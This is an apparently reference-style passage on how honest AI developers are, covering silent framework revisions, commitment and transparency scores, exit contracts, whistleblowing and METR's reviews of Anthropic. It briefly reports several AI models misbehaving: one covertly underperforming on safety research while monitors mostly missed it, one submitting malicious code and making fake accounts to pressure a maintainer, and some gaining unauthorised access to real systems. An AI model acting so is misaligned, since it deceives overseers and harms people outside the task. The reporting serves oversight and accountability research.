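The 67% rate gives every change equal weight, so it probably exaggerates how badly the announcement would have misinformed an ordinary reader. That reader would have learned that Anthropic no longer promised to stop on its own, which matters more than the missing list. But an insurer or government that relied on the security audits would have had to compare the two texts to find out what had happened to the audits.

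Anthropic could easily have made this comparison. Zhu says it provided marked-up comparisons for five of its seven revisions (the study's own list of versions implies eight), but not for the largest. For the next revision, from 3.0 to 3.1, Zhu found that the marked-up text showed all five material changes. On the strict reading, the accompanying changelog and version history would have identified only three on their own. The weakness of a marked-up text is that it shows trivial edits alongside important ones, and readers have to tell them apart.

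Anthropic had been less open about an earlier change to its promise to pause. Its first framework, from 2023, committed it to pause if its safety procedures couldn't keep up with its models. In the 2024 version, the company said instead that it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until it had the required safeguards. Zhu found no mention of this in the changelog. Dario Amodei led the company both times, so his character is unlikely to explain why it was silent about the 2024 change and open about the one in 2026. The 2026 change was larger and many more people were watching, so it was harder to leave unmentioned.

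### Ignorance or display?

Zhu thinks the many partially announced changes in the study fit structural secrecy, one of the two explanations introduced earlier for how an organisation's statements come to differ from what it does. The people who write a changelog describe the revision theme by theme, as they understood it, and don't keep track of every commitment that changed under each theme.

But readers also heard less about weakenings than about strengthenings, which Zhu expects from decoupling but not from structural secrecy. Zhu is describing a pattern in the documents and, as with Google DeepMind's missing number, doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything.

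The evidence for decoupling is weaker than the comparison of 70% with 52% suggests. On the lenient reading, developers were silent about 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, so they mentioned the subject of the promise about equally often in both cases. But they were less likely to say what had happened to a promise when they had weakened it. Writing that a schedule has been "adjusted" is true but mildly misleading, and a developer might do it out of tact or haste, or to look good.

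Much of the gap also comes from one revision, Google DeepMind's move from version 3.0 to 3.1, in which the company fully announced eight of ten strengthenings and none of six weakenings. Without it, the strict figures are 69% for weakenings and 59% for strengthenings, a gap that chance could fairly easily produce.

If the cause is decoupling, a more honest author would therefore improve a changelog. If the cause is mostly structural secrecy, assigning someone to compare the two texts line by line would help more. Zhu recommends requiring developers to list each material change and its direction, which would help in either case.

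### How reliable the count is

Zhu was the only human who classified the changes. A Claude model did a first pass, repeated it three times and later re-coded the disputed cases without seeing the earlier answers. Zhu then settled the disagreements, but had also written the coding rules and had a hypothesis to test. Anthropic, one of the companies studied, makes Claude, so the model's classifications may have been biased in the company's favour, although the results for Anthropic aren't especially flattering.

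Two other Claude models classified a sample of fifty changes. They nearly always agreed with Zhu about whether a change was material, but agreed much less about whether the developer had announced it. Their agreement scores on the second question were 0.59 and 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced. The two models' strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, against Zhu's 58%, so using a different coder might shift the overall rate by a few points without changing the general conclusion.

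The lenient rate is more sensitive to how disputed cases are classified. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined those cases and reclassified many changes from silent to partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

Both rates also depend on how finely one divides a framework, since splitting one promise into three can turn one silent change into three. When Zhu counted whole sections instead, and treated a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the rates fell to 49% and 20%. Nobody has applied the method to the policies of banks or drug companies, so it is unknown whether AI developers are unusually likely to revise their policies without announcing it.

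### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House persuaded fifteen AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. Their promises included testing their models for dangers, sharing information about risks and protecting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Someone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

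Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

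A zero means the researchers didn't find enough public evidence, not that the company broke its word. Except in the commitment on public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to publish how they kept their promises. A company that guards its weights well but never mentions it gets the same zero as one that leaves them unprotected. It may have a good reason for saying nothing, since a detailed description of its defences could help a thief. But Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the security indicators, so the others could probably say more.

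The scoring could also be too generous. The researchers used only what companies published about themselves, and left out leaks and press reports. This made the comparison fairer, but a company could earn a point by falsely claiming to have done something. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Many companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images because they didn't make models that produce either.

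OpenAI leads Anthropic by one indicator, 25 to 24. Two of the researchers scored each company separately and at first disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, or roughly seven per company. They settled these disagreements by discussion, but a one-point lead is too small to show that OpenAI kept its promises better. The study does give good reason to think that both companies published far more evidence of keeping their promises than Apple did.

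### Two indices of openness and safety

The White House study measured companies against their own promises. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured what thirteen companies disclose, whether or not they had promised to. Its 100 indicators cover training data, computing power, tests, risks and how people use the models. The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Some of the fall may be because the researchers rewrote many of the indicators, but some companies also stopped publishing information they had published before.

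Undisclosed practices earn no credit in this index either, but that is less of a problem when measuring transparency than when measuring kept promises. The index roughly measures candour as this reference defines it, but not honesty, because a company that openly refuses to describe its training data scores badly even though it has misled no one.

IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid the bottom of the table but gain little by reaching the top. Anthropic disclosed everything that OpenAI did except rewards for people who find flaws and a policy on keeping users' data. It also disclosed some things that OpenAI didn't, even though the researchers had to gather Anthropic's information themselves and companies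 that prepare their own reports generally score higher.

The three companies with the highest scores sell mainly to other businesses. Stanford CRFM's website *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that business-focused developers got around five times as many points as the others for disclosures about data, computing power and other inputs. Customers who have to satisfy their own lawyers and auditors may ask for this information and pay for it. That would explain IBM's score without reference to the character of the people who run it.

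The broader *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 2026, and seven outside experts graded them. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For information sharing, Anthropic got a B+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B−.

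The institute sent the nine companies a questionnaire to learn about practices they hadn't disclosed, and five answered. It acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company has poor safety practices or just doesn't describe them. It also uses news reports and independent tests of the models, but it has to assume that official reports are truthful. The index therefore provides some evidence of how candid a company is, but very little of whether it lies. The grades also reflect matters other than honesty, such as military contracts and whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence.

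The index found that leaders' reassuring public messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI differ from how the companies behave commercially and what they want from legislators. The Future of Life Institute concludes that stated commitments are an unreliable guide to safety practices. This can happen without the leaders lying. A chief executive can sincerely favour regulation in an interview while the company's lobbyists, who report to that executive, oppose each particular bill as badly written. An outsider who listened only to the interview would predict the company's conduct wrongly.

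### Bad news about their own models

Developers sometimes publish findings that make their own models look bad. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when researchers described the work as safety research, and about 16% when they described it as research on making AI more capable. OpenAI hadn't found the exact cause.

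A month earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment of an incident in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The test ran with internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

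These reports are candid, but some parts are better evidence about the company than others. A developer can present its model's misbehaviour as a scientific finding about a hard problem that every developer faces, so no manager has to admit a mistake and readers may admire the company for looking. OpenAI also reported that its monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour. That reflects badly on safeguards the company had built and relied on, so a company that cared only about its image would have had more reason to omit this than the misbehaviour itself.

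A disclosure is also stronger evidence of candour when the news would not have come out anyway. The UK institute published its own account of the incident in October, so Anthropic could choose how to describe it but not whether the public heard about it. OpenAI had noticed its model's poor work internally, and outsiders might not have found out for a long time. On this point, OpenAI's disclosure is the stronger evidence.

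Some evidence suggests that companies are more open about their models than about themselves. Wan and colleagues found that developers tend to disclose tests of what their models can do and what risks they pose. They disclose much less about their training data, their computing power and how people use their products, all of which could interest competitors, copyright lawyers or regulators. Even the tests are hard to check, since companies often publish too little for others to repeat them. Anthropic, for example, publishes long reports about its models' failings, but on the strict reading it did not announce most of the changes in its largest framework revision.

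If candour is a local trait in Doris's sense, this is unsurprising. Researchers often want to publish what they find, and their managers lose little by letting them. Other people, such as lawyers and policy staff, decide how to describe a weaker promise, and they may have different habits. Anthropic's correction of its February risk report is therefore better evidence about the company than the company's criticism of Claude, because the mistake was Anthropic's own.

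An observer can allow for this by giving such reports modest weight. Suppose 70% of developers that are candid about their own conduct publish bad findings about their models, and 50% of other developers do too. An observer who was 80% sure that a developer was candid about its own conduct would become about 85% sure after reading such a report.

### Do the records match the reputations?

The table below shows the results for six developers. The first two columns combine all of each developer's revisions for which Zhu could calculate a rate.

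| Developer | Silent changes (strict) | Silent changes (lenient) | White House score | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 57% | 24% | 83% | C |
| Anthropic | 62% | 24% | 80% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 63% | 27% | 77% (Google) | C |
| Meta | 67% | 42% | 67% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 86% | 62% | 73% | Not graded |
| xAI | No account published | No account published | Didn't sign | F |

OpenAI did best on the White House rubric and had the lowest strict rate of silent changes. On the two broader indices it did worse than Anthropic, but not by a wide margin. Someone going by testimony about the companies' leaders would probably have ranked OpenAI well below Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because Sam Altman has faced far more, and more public, accusations of lying from former colleagues than Dario Amodei or Demis Hassabis has. That testimony is very uneven, however, and there is no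 agreed ranking of the leaders by honesty.

OpenAI was slightly better than the other two developers at telling readers about its changes, but that is only one part of institutional honesty and doesn't mean that OpenAI is the most honest of the three. Its silent revision rate comes from a single revision with 42 material changes, and the margin of error runs from 42% to 71%. That revision also weakened, removed or relocated 30 of the 32 existing commitments that it materially changed.

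The order also depends on whether Anthropic's five marked-up revisions are counted. Zhu gives these a silent rate of zero but leaves them out of the company's total. One of them contained five material changes. If the other four contained nine in total, including all five revisions would bring Anthropic's strict rate just below OpenAI's. An outsider who cares about how a company usually announces its revisions should probably include them, because Anthropic published the comparisons voluntarily.

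Someone who favours judging companies by their leaders could add that the measures in the table wouldn't detect the conduct that Altman's critics allege, which is giving false assurances to colleagues and directors. The White House study and the AI Safety Index rely mostly on official documents being truthful, so a company that lied skilfully in those documents would do well on both. The silent revision rate doesn't have this weakness, because it compares one published text with another. But it covers only changelogs, which no one has suggested Altman writes.

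Lists of known lies and broken promises have a different problem, which is that they can favour companies that promise little. The website AI Lab Watch has a page of what it calls integrity incidents at frontier developers. In the comments on the site's *New page*, a reader was pleasantly surprised by how short the Google DeepMind section was. AI Lab Watch replied that this counted slightly in the company's favour, but that OpenAI and Anthropic talk more and make more commitments, so they have more opportunities to break them. It knew of no such incidents at xAI, apart from Musk's personal conduct, because the company never talked about safety, and it warned readers not to infer that xAI was trustworthy. To compare companies fairly, an observer would need to know what share of its promises each company had broken and how hard people had looked for broken promises.

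The largest differences in these records are between the leading developers and the rest, and several of these differences have explanations that don't involve character. The six highest scores in the White House study belong to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes advice on meeting such commitments. The companies that signed first also scored higher than those that signed later. xAI publishes no accounts of its revisions and gets failing grades, which fits its owner's reputation but would also fit a company with a small safety staff hurrying to catch up.

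Changes over time are harder to explain by leaders' character than differences between companies, because a stable trait can't by itself cause a change. Of the six developers that appear in all three editions of the transparency index, Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores in 2023 and the lowest in 2025. Mark Zuckerberg ran Meta throughout, and Altman ran OpenAI except for five days. Between the winter and summer editions of the AI Safety Index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh, with the same people in charge. The leaders may have reacted to new circumstances in ways that reveal their characters, but an observer in 2023 who knew only their characters would have had little reason to predict these changes.

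Only four developers have a result in every column of the table, too few to show how strongly leaders' honesty and companies' honesty are related. Someone who ranked four companies at random would get the order exactly right one time in 24, and right with only one neighbouring pair swapped one time in eight. Even a good match between records and reputations would therefore be weak evidence, particularly as people partly base a leader's reputation on what the company has done. The records can count against the stronger claim that a leader whom many colleagues call dishonest will produce a company with a visibly worse public record than its rivals. OpenAI's record is not visibly worse than its rivals', at least on these measures.

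The records also give an outsider a base rate that a judgement of character would have to improve on. In seven of the eight revisions with an account, the developer left more than half of the material changes unidentified on the strict reading, and in the eighth it left 48% unidentified. An observer who knew nothing about who ran the company and predicted "more than half" every time would have been right seven times out of eight.

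## What insiders and outside reviewers reveal

Comparing a company's published texts can reveal that it dropped a promise without saying so, but not what it knew at the time, which outsiders need to know to tell a lie from an honest mistake. People with inside access can compare what a company says with what it knows. METR, for example, had read the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 statement about how much AI was speeding up its research, so it could tell that the public version sounded more certain than the company was.

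Employees and outside reviewers both have this kind of access, but with different limits. Employees see the company's work every day and notice things nobody meant to show them, but their pay, shares and sometimes contracts give them reasons to keep quiet. Reviewers expect to publish, but mostly see what the company gives them.

### Exit contracts

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to reveal its existence. Employees who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused anyway, expecting to lose equity he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth.

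Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. People sign documents without studying every clause, so his signature doesn't settle whether he was telling the truth. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released them from the promise unless the company had made the same promise to them.

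Anthropic had used such terms too, and AI Lab Watch lists them on its page of integrity incidents. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in an online forum in July 2024 that the company had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said it had never tied them to vested equity, had started removing them in June, and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. He also regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could reveal that they had signed. Mikhail Samin accuses McCandlish of misdescribing the contracts in this last remark, because critics say at least one agreement plainly required secrecy.

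These contracts matter to outsiders mainly because they change how much outsiders can infer from silence. Suppose 20 people leave a developer and none of them criticises it. If 10% of leavers would speak out at a dishonest company and 1% at an honest one, the chance of complete silence is about 12% at the dishonest company and 82% at the honest one. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 6.7 in favour of honesty, which would raise an observer's confidence that the company is honest from 80% to 96%.

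Suppose that a contract silences 95% of the people who would have spoken. The chance that nobody speaks is then 90% at the dishonest company and 99% at the honest one, so the ratio falls to about 1.1 and confidence rises only to 81%. An observer who doesn't know about the contract will still use the first calculation and trust the company far too much. A clause hiding the contract's existence is therefore worse than the promise not to criticise, because it stops outsiders from discounting the silence.

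The same contract makes criticism more informative. Someone who gives up most of their wealth to be free to speak probably means what they say, though they can still be wrong about the company.

### An open letter and two resignations

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies know a great deal about their systems' risks that the public doesn't, have only weak obligations to share this information with governments, and can't all be relied on to share it voluntarily. They did not identify any particular false statement, and their letter was more general than the headline of TIME's article about it, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024).

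They asked companies to stop using contracts that forbid criticism over risks, to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, and many of the dangers that concerned them were not yet regulated. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and agreed that debate about the technology was important.

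All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. That is some evidence that they feared the consequences, whatever OpenAI's written policy was. But an unnamed signatory risks less by exaggerating, and readers can't check whether their job gave them relevant knowledge.

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed, agreed that the danger was serious. He personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, although he judged current models to be low-risk. The two may have disagreed more about whether staying would help than about the facts, and their choices don't show which of them is more honest.

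Coxon's warning is also mainly about recklessness. A company can take a risk that many of its staff consider unacceptable and still be honest, if it describes the risk openly and accurately. To use a resignation as evidence of dishonesty, an outsider needs the former employee to say which public statement was false or misleading and what the company knew at the time.

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, so he was unusually well placed to judge their honesty. By early October he had quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to the news site Digital Market Reports. OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. A broken culture could mean that managers pressed the reports' writers to soften findings, or it could mean overwork and quarrels about priorities. Only the first would be a reason to disbelieve the reports,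 and OpenAI's response doesn't address it.

### Who exposes fraud, and what happens to them

Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 cases of corporate fraud in other industries. Of the cases that management did not reveal itself, employees exposed only about 17%. That was still more than auditors (about 10%) or the SEC (about 7%), whose job is to check accounts.

Employees who spoke up often suffered for it. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the person said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Money also made a visible difference. In healthcare, where the government pays people who expose fraud against it a share of what it recovers, employees brought about 41% of cases to light, compared with 14% in other industries. Greater honesty among healthcare workers is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Whether an honest employee tells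 outsiders what they know seems to depend a good deal on the consequences for them.

AI employees often own shares in their company, so exposing a false safety claim may cost them money. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases, but only for breaches of securities law, such as misleading investors. An employee therefore couldn't earn a reward for reporting that a developer misled the public about a danger that investors didn't care about. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had made staff give up their right to such rewards. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make disclosures the law allows.

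California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers but doesn't pay them. Frontier developers can't use contracts or policies to stop certain employees from reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and they can't retaliate against those who do. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a covered employee who reasonably believes the company has made one can report it. If the employee is dismissed and shows that the report contributed, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

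Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and bring the reports to their officers and directors every quarter. This could help when a middle manager would otherwise not pass bad news on, if staff believe the channel is anonymous.

The protection covers only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the communications team who knows that a press release is false may fall outside it. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to act, but not reports to journalists. Outsiders would then learn about the problem only if the authorities acted publicly, so a government can get better information about a company without any change in the company's public record.

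### What METR found at Anthropic

Outside review doesn't depend on an insider being brave enough to come forward. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments about risk, and its access has varied a lot. In June 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and received a little more information from the company. This was enough for METR to judge that the model was probably on trend, but not to put an upper limit on its abilities.

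METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows that an outside reviewer can find flaws in a developer's argument even with fairly narrow access. In its February risk report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. According to the review, this argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" and that the survey provided little evidence either way. Even if the 15 people who answered had all said no and had been a random sample, up to about 18% of staff might have said yes.

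METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on what Anthropic presented. Nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic doubted the conclusion, so someone judging personal honesty would have found no fault. But institutional honesty requires a company to have good reason to believe what it says, and Anthropic's reasons didn't support its conclusion, even though the conclusion was true.

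Anthropic then prepared changes to the report, and METR reviewed the new version too. METR published both reviews and recommended that readers use the first, which assessed the original report. Without it, readers would have seen only the corrected argument. METR did much the same for an earlier report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but disputed how sensitive Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour were.

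#### The October review

In August 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims it did not intend (misalignment). For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during the publication process.

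Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to be very dangerous, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than readers of that version would suppose.

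Outsiders could not have found this in the public report because Anthropic had withheld the evidence that weakened its case. The omission was not necessarily dishonest, since details of how a monitoring system fails can help someone defeat it. But Anthropic could have withheld the examples and still told the public how much those examples should lower confidence in the monitoring.

#### The November assessment

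METR's next assignment was much larger. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens (the units in which companies charge for using a model), which METR mostly used for data analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR interviewed roughly 15 employees and reviewed staff surveys, staffing data, training compute and the performance of released and unreleased models. The access exceeded METR's expectations, as Brinsa notes, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance.

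Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. When they included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. The difference may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

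With a range this wide, METR could not show that Anthropic's August statement had been false, only that it was worded too confidently.

Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence because, it said, the evidence could help other developers. METR reported this reason without endorsing it. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers knew what kinds of things were missing, but METR said they still had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The redactions would look the same whether Anthropic wanted to slow down a race or to protect its lead.

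McCandlish, now Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. A committee of British MPs then asked about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied on December 4 that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report. White called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

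An open refusal like this isn't dishonest, and an outsider should prefer it to a vague promise of transparency. But it limits who can check the reviewer. Commons committees can take evidence in private, which would have been less likely to help a competitor than publication, but White didn't offer that in the letter.

Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic amended its securities filing to say that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, rather than that it might soon meet it. The company based this statement on what it expected of future models rather than on what it had observed, and so avoided conceding that its August sentence had been wrong.

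The order of events doesn't prove that METR's work caused the change. Securities lawyers may have wanted clearer wording, or new results may have come in. But a company that knows an evaluator will publish an estimate of "around twice" has a strong reason not to leave investors with "not yet by a factor of 2".

### A proposal for proper audits

METR conducted each of its reviews under a separate agreement with different terms. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a regular system in which independent experts with deep access to non-public information verify developers' claims about safety and security. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including the models it sells, how it makes safety decisions and how it uses models internally.

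The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels. At AAL-1, which matched the best practice of early 2026, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. AAL-2 requires auditors to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

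AAL-3 and AAL-4 require auditors to take even less for granted. At AAL-4, the highest level, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Neither level is technically and organisationally feasible yet. For now, even a good audit depends partly on whether staff answer the auditors' questions truthfully, so their character still matters.

Auditors need more access at higher levels. This can include access to a model's internal workings, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a company could let a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on its premises, or have an AI system summarise it for them. The public might see only a redacted report, but the board, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full one. Anthropic's reply to the MPs suggests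 that companies and public bodies may disagree about when regulators should get the full report.

METR's November assessment had some features of AAL-2, such as extensive internal data and interviews, but it covered only one question at one company. The October review relied on a single document from the company, so it was closer to AAL-1.

Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards for auditors' independence:

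- Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships.
- Standard terms of engagement would stop a developer from shopping around for a lenient auditor.
- People moving between developers and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait before working on the other side.
- A separate body, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

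They also call for urgent research into ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions.

The proposal would create a lot of work for evaluation organisations, and three of its co-authors are from one, METR. That is a reason to ask whether audits would be worth their cost, but it doesn't affect the more basic argument that a company shouldn't be the only one to check its own claims.

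### Can a dependent reviewer be trusted?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR, by its own account, has staff with strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR might have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic if it followed the rules for accountants, who can't audit people they have lived with or dated. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

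Dario Amodei compared embedding evaluators in AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place in large banks. Gyges is right that this comparison makes the arrangement sound better than it is. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, and a supervisor who finds something wrong can order the bank to fix it. If Anthropic ended its agreement with METR, METR could say so publicly but do little else.

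A reviewer that depends on a company for access has a reason to avoid offending it. METR's published criticisms suggest that it hasn't simply become lenient. In all four of the 2026 reviews of risk arguments discussed here, it rejected part of Anthropic's reasoning or wording, but agreed that the risk was low or very low. Anthropic may have been right about the risk each time. It may also be easier for a reviewer to criticise an argument than to tell the company that grants it access that its models are too dangerous.

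An observer can allow for this. Suppose METR would agree 95% of the time when the risk really was low, and 60% of the time when it wasn't. Its agreement would then raise an observer's confidence that the risk was low from 80% to about 86%. The chance of METR agreeing when the risk isn't low can't be very small if METR isn't confident that the available methods would detect a higher risk.

The objection that reviewers see selected material is more serious for some reviews than others. A reviewer who reads only the company's report can find a bad argument in it but not a missing fact. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the redactions would hide from the public. However, METR has acknowledged that the practices it used for this pilot would not have withstood a developer that was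 trying to game the review.

Anthropic has since loosened its terms. In October, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026) gives the details in a Ukrainian article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. The table compares the new terms with those of the two earlier reviews.

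| | What METR could use | What Anthropic could stop |
|---|---|---|
| October review | Anthropic's internal risk report | Publication of the review, or any part of it |
| November assessment | Internal data, the private risk report and about 15 interviews | Publication of any non-public information |
| New arrangement | Company laptops, office space and internal tools for six researchers | Publication of information in narrow categories set in advance |

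Under the new arrangement, METR may also say whether it thinks a redaction is justified. This would have helped readers in November, when they had only the company's reason. The permitted categories of redaction include customers' data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. Outsiders will have a better idea of how narrow these categories are in practice when METR publishes its first findings under these terms, because they can then see whether Anthropic again removes most of the best evidence.

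Six people is still a small number for a company with thousands of employees. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and with Accenture, a consulting firm and commercial partner of Anthropic. By Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally, so outsiders would want to know how much business Accenture does with the company. METR receives access and tokens from several of the developers it assesses, which is a smaller but not trivial dependence.

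METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an assessment for which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. One advantage of relying on so few reviewers is that a single team with access to four companies can compare them in a way that a former employee of only one cannot. But if the team's methods miss something at one company, they are likely to miss it at the others too.

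A request for material can also lead a company to discover something it had missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. While collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from seven months earlier, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then ran an initial scan of roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

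The July disclosure could be incomplete without anyone being dishonest, and a more honest chief executive would not have found the missing transcripts. Someone at the company had to look for them because an outsider asked. Charnock and colleagues also mention a METR researcher who spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found weaknesses the company hadn't known about. They cite research suggesting that employees tend to do better work when they expect an audit.

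### What an honest employee can change

Employees can change what a company says if they see a statement before it goes out and have some power over it. Someone who refuses to approve a misleading sentence may get it rewritten, and outsiders will never know there was a dispute. Employees without that power can mostly just affect what outsiders learn, by leaking, complaining to a regulator or resigning.

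A company may change its behavior once outsiders learn about it. OpenAI withdrew its exit terms within days of Vox's reports, although staff had been signing them for years. Anthropic says it started removing its own terms on June 1, shortly after the scandal at OpenAI and before the public argument about Anthropic's contracts. It may have acted on principle, or it may have expected journalists to ask about its contracts next. Either way, a former OpenAI employee's refusal to sign probably helped change Anthropic's contracts.

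Resigning in protest warns the public once, but it can also weaken the review of every later report, which is harder to see. Suppose ten people take turns reviewing a developer's safety reports, three for each report, and two of the ten would object to a misleading sentence. At least one of the two will be among the reviewers 53% of the time. If one of them resigns and the company hires someone who would not object, the figure drops to 30%. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff in October 2026 to leave the frontier developers. If many do, outsiders should probably place less trust in the statements those companies make afterwards.

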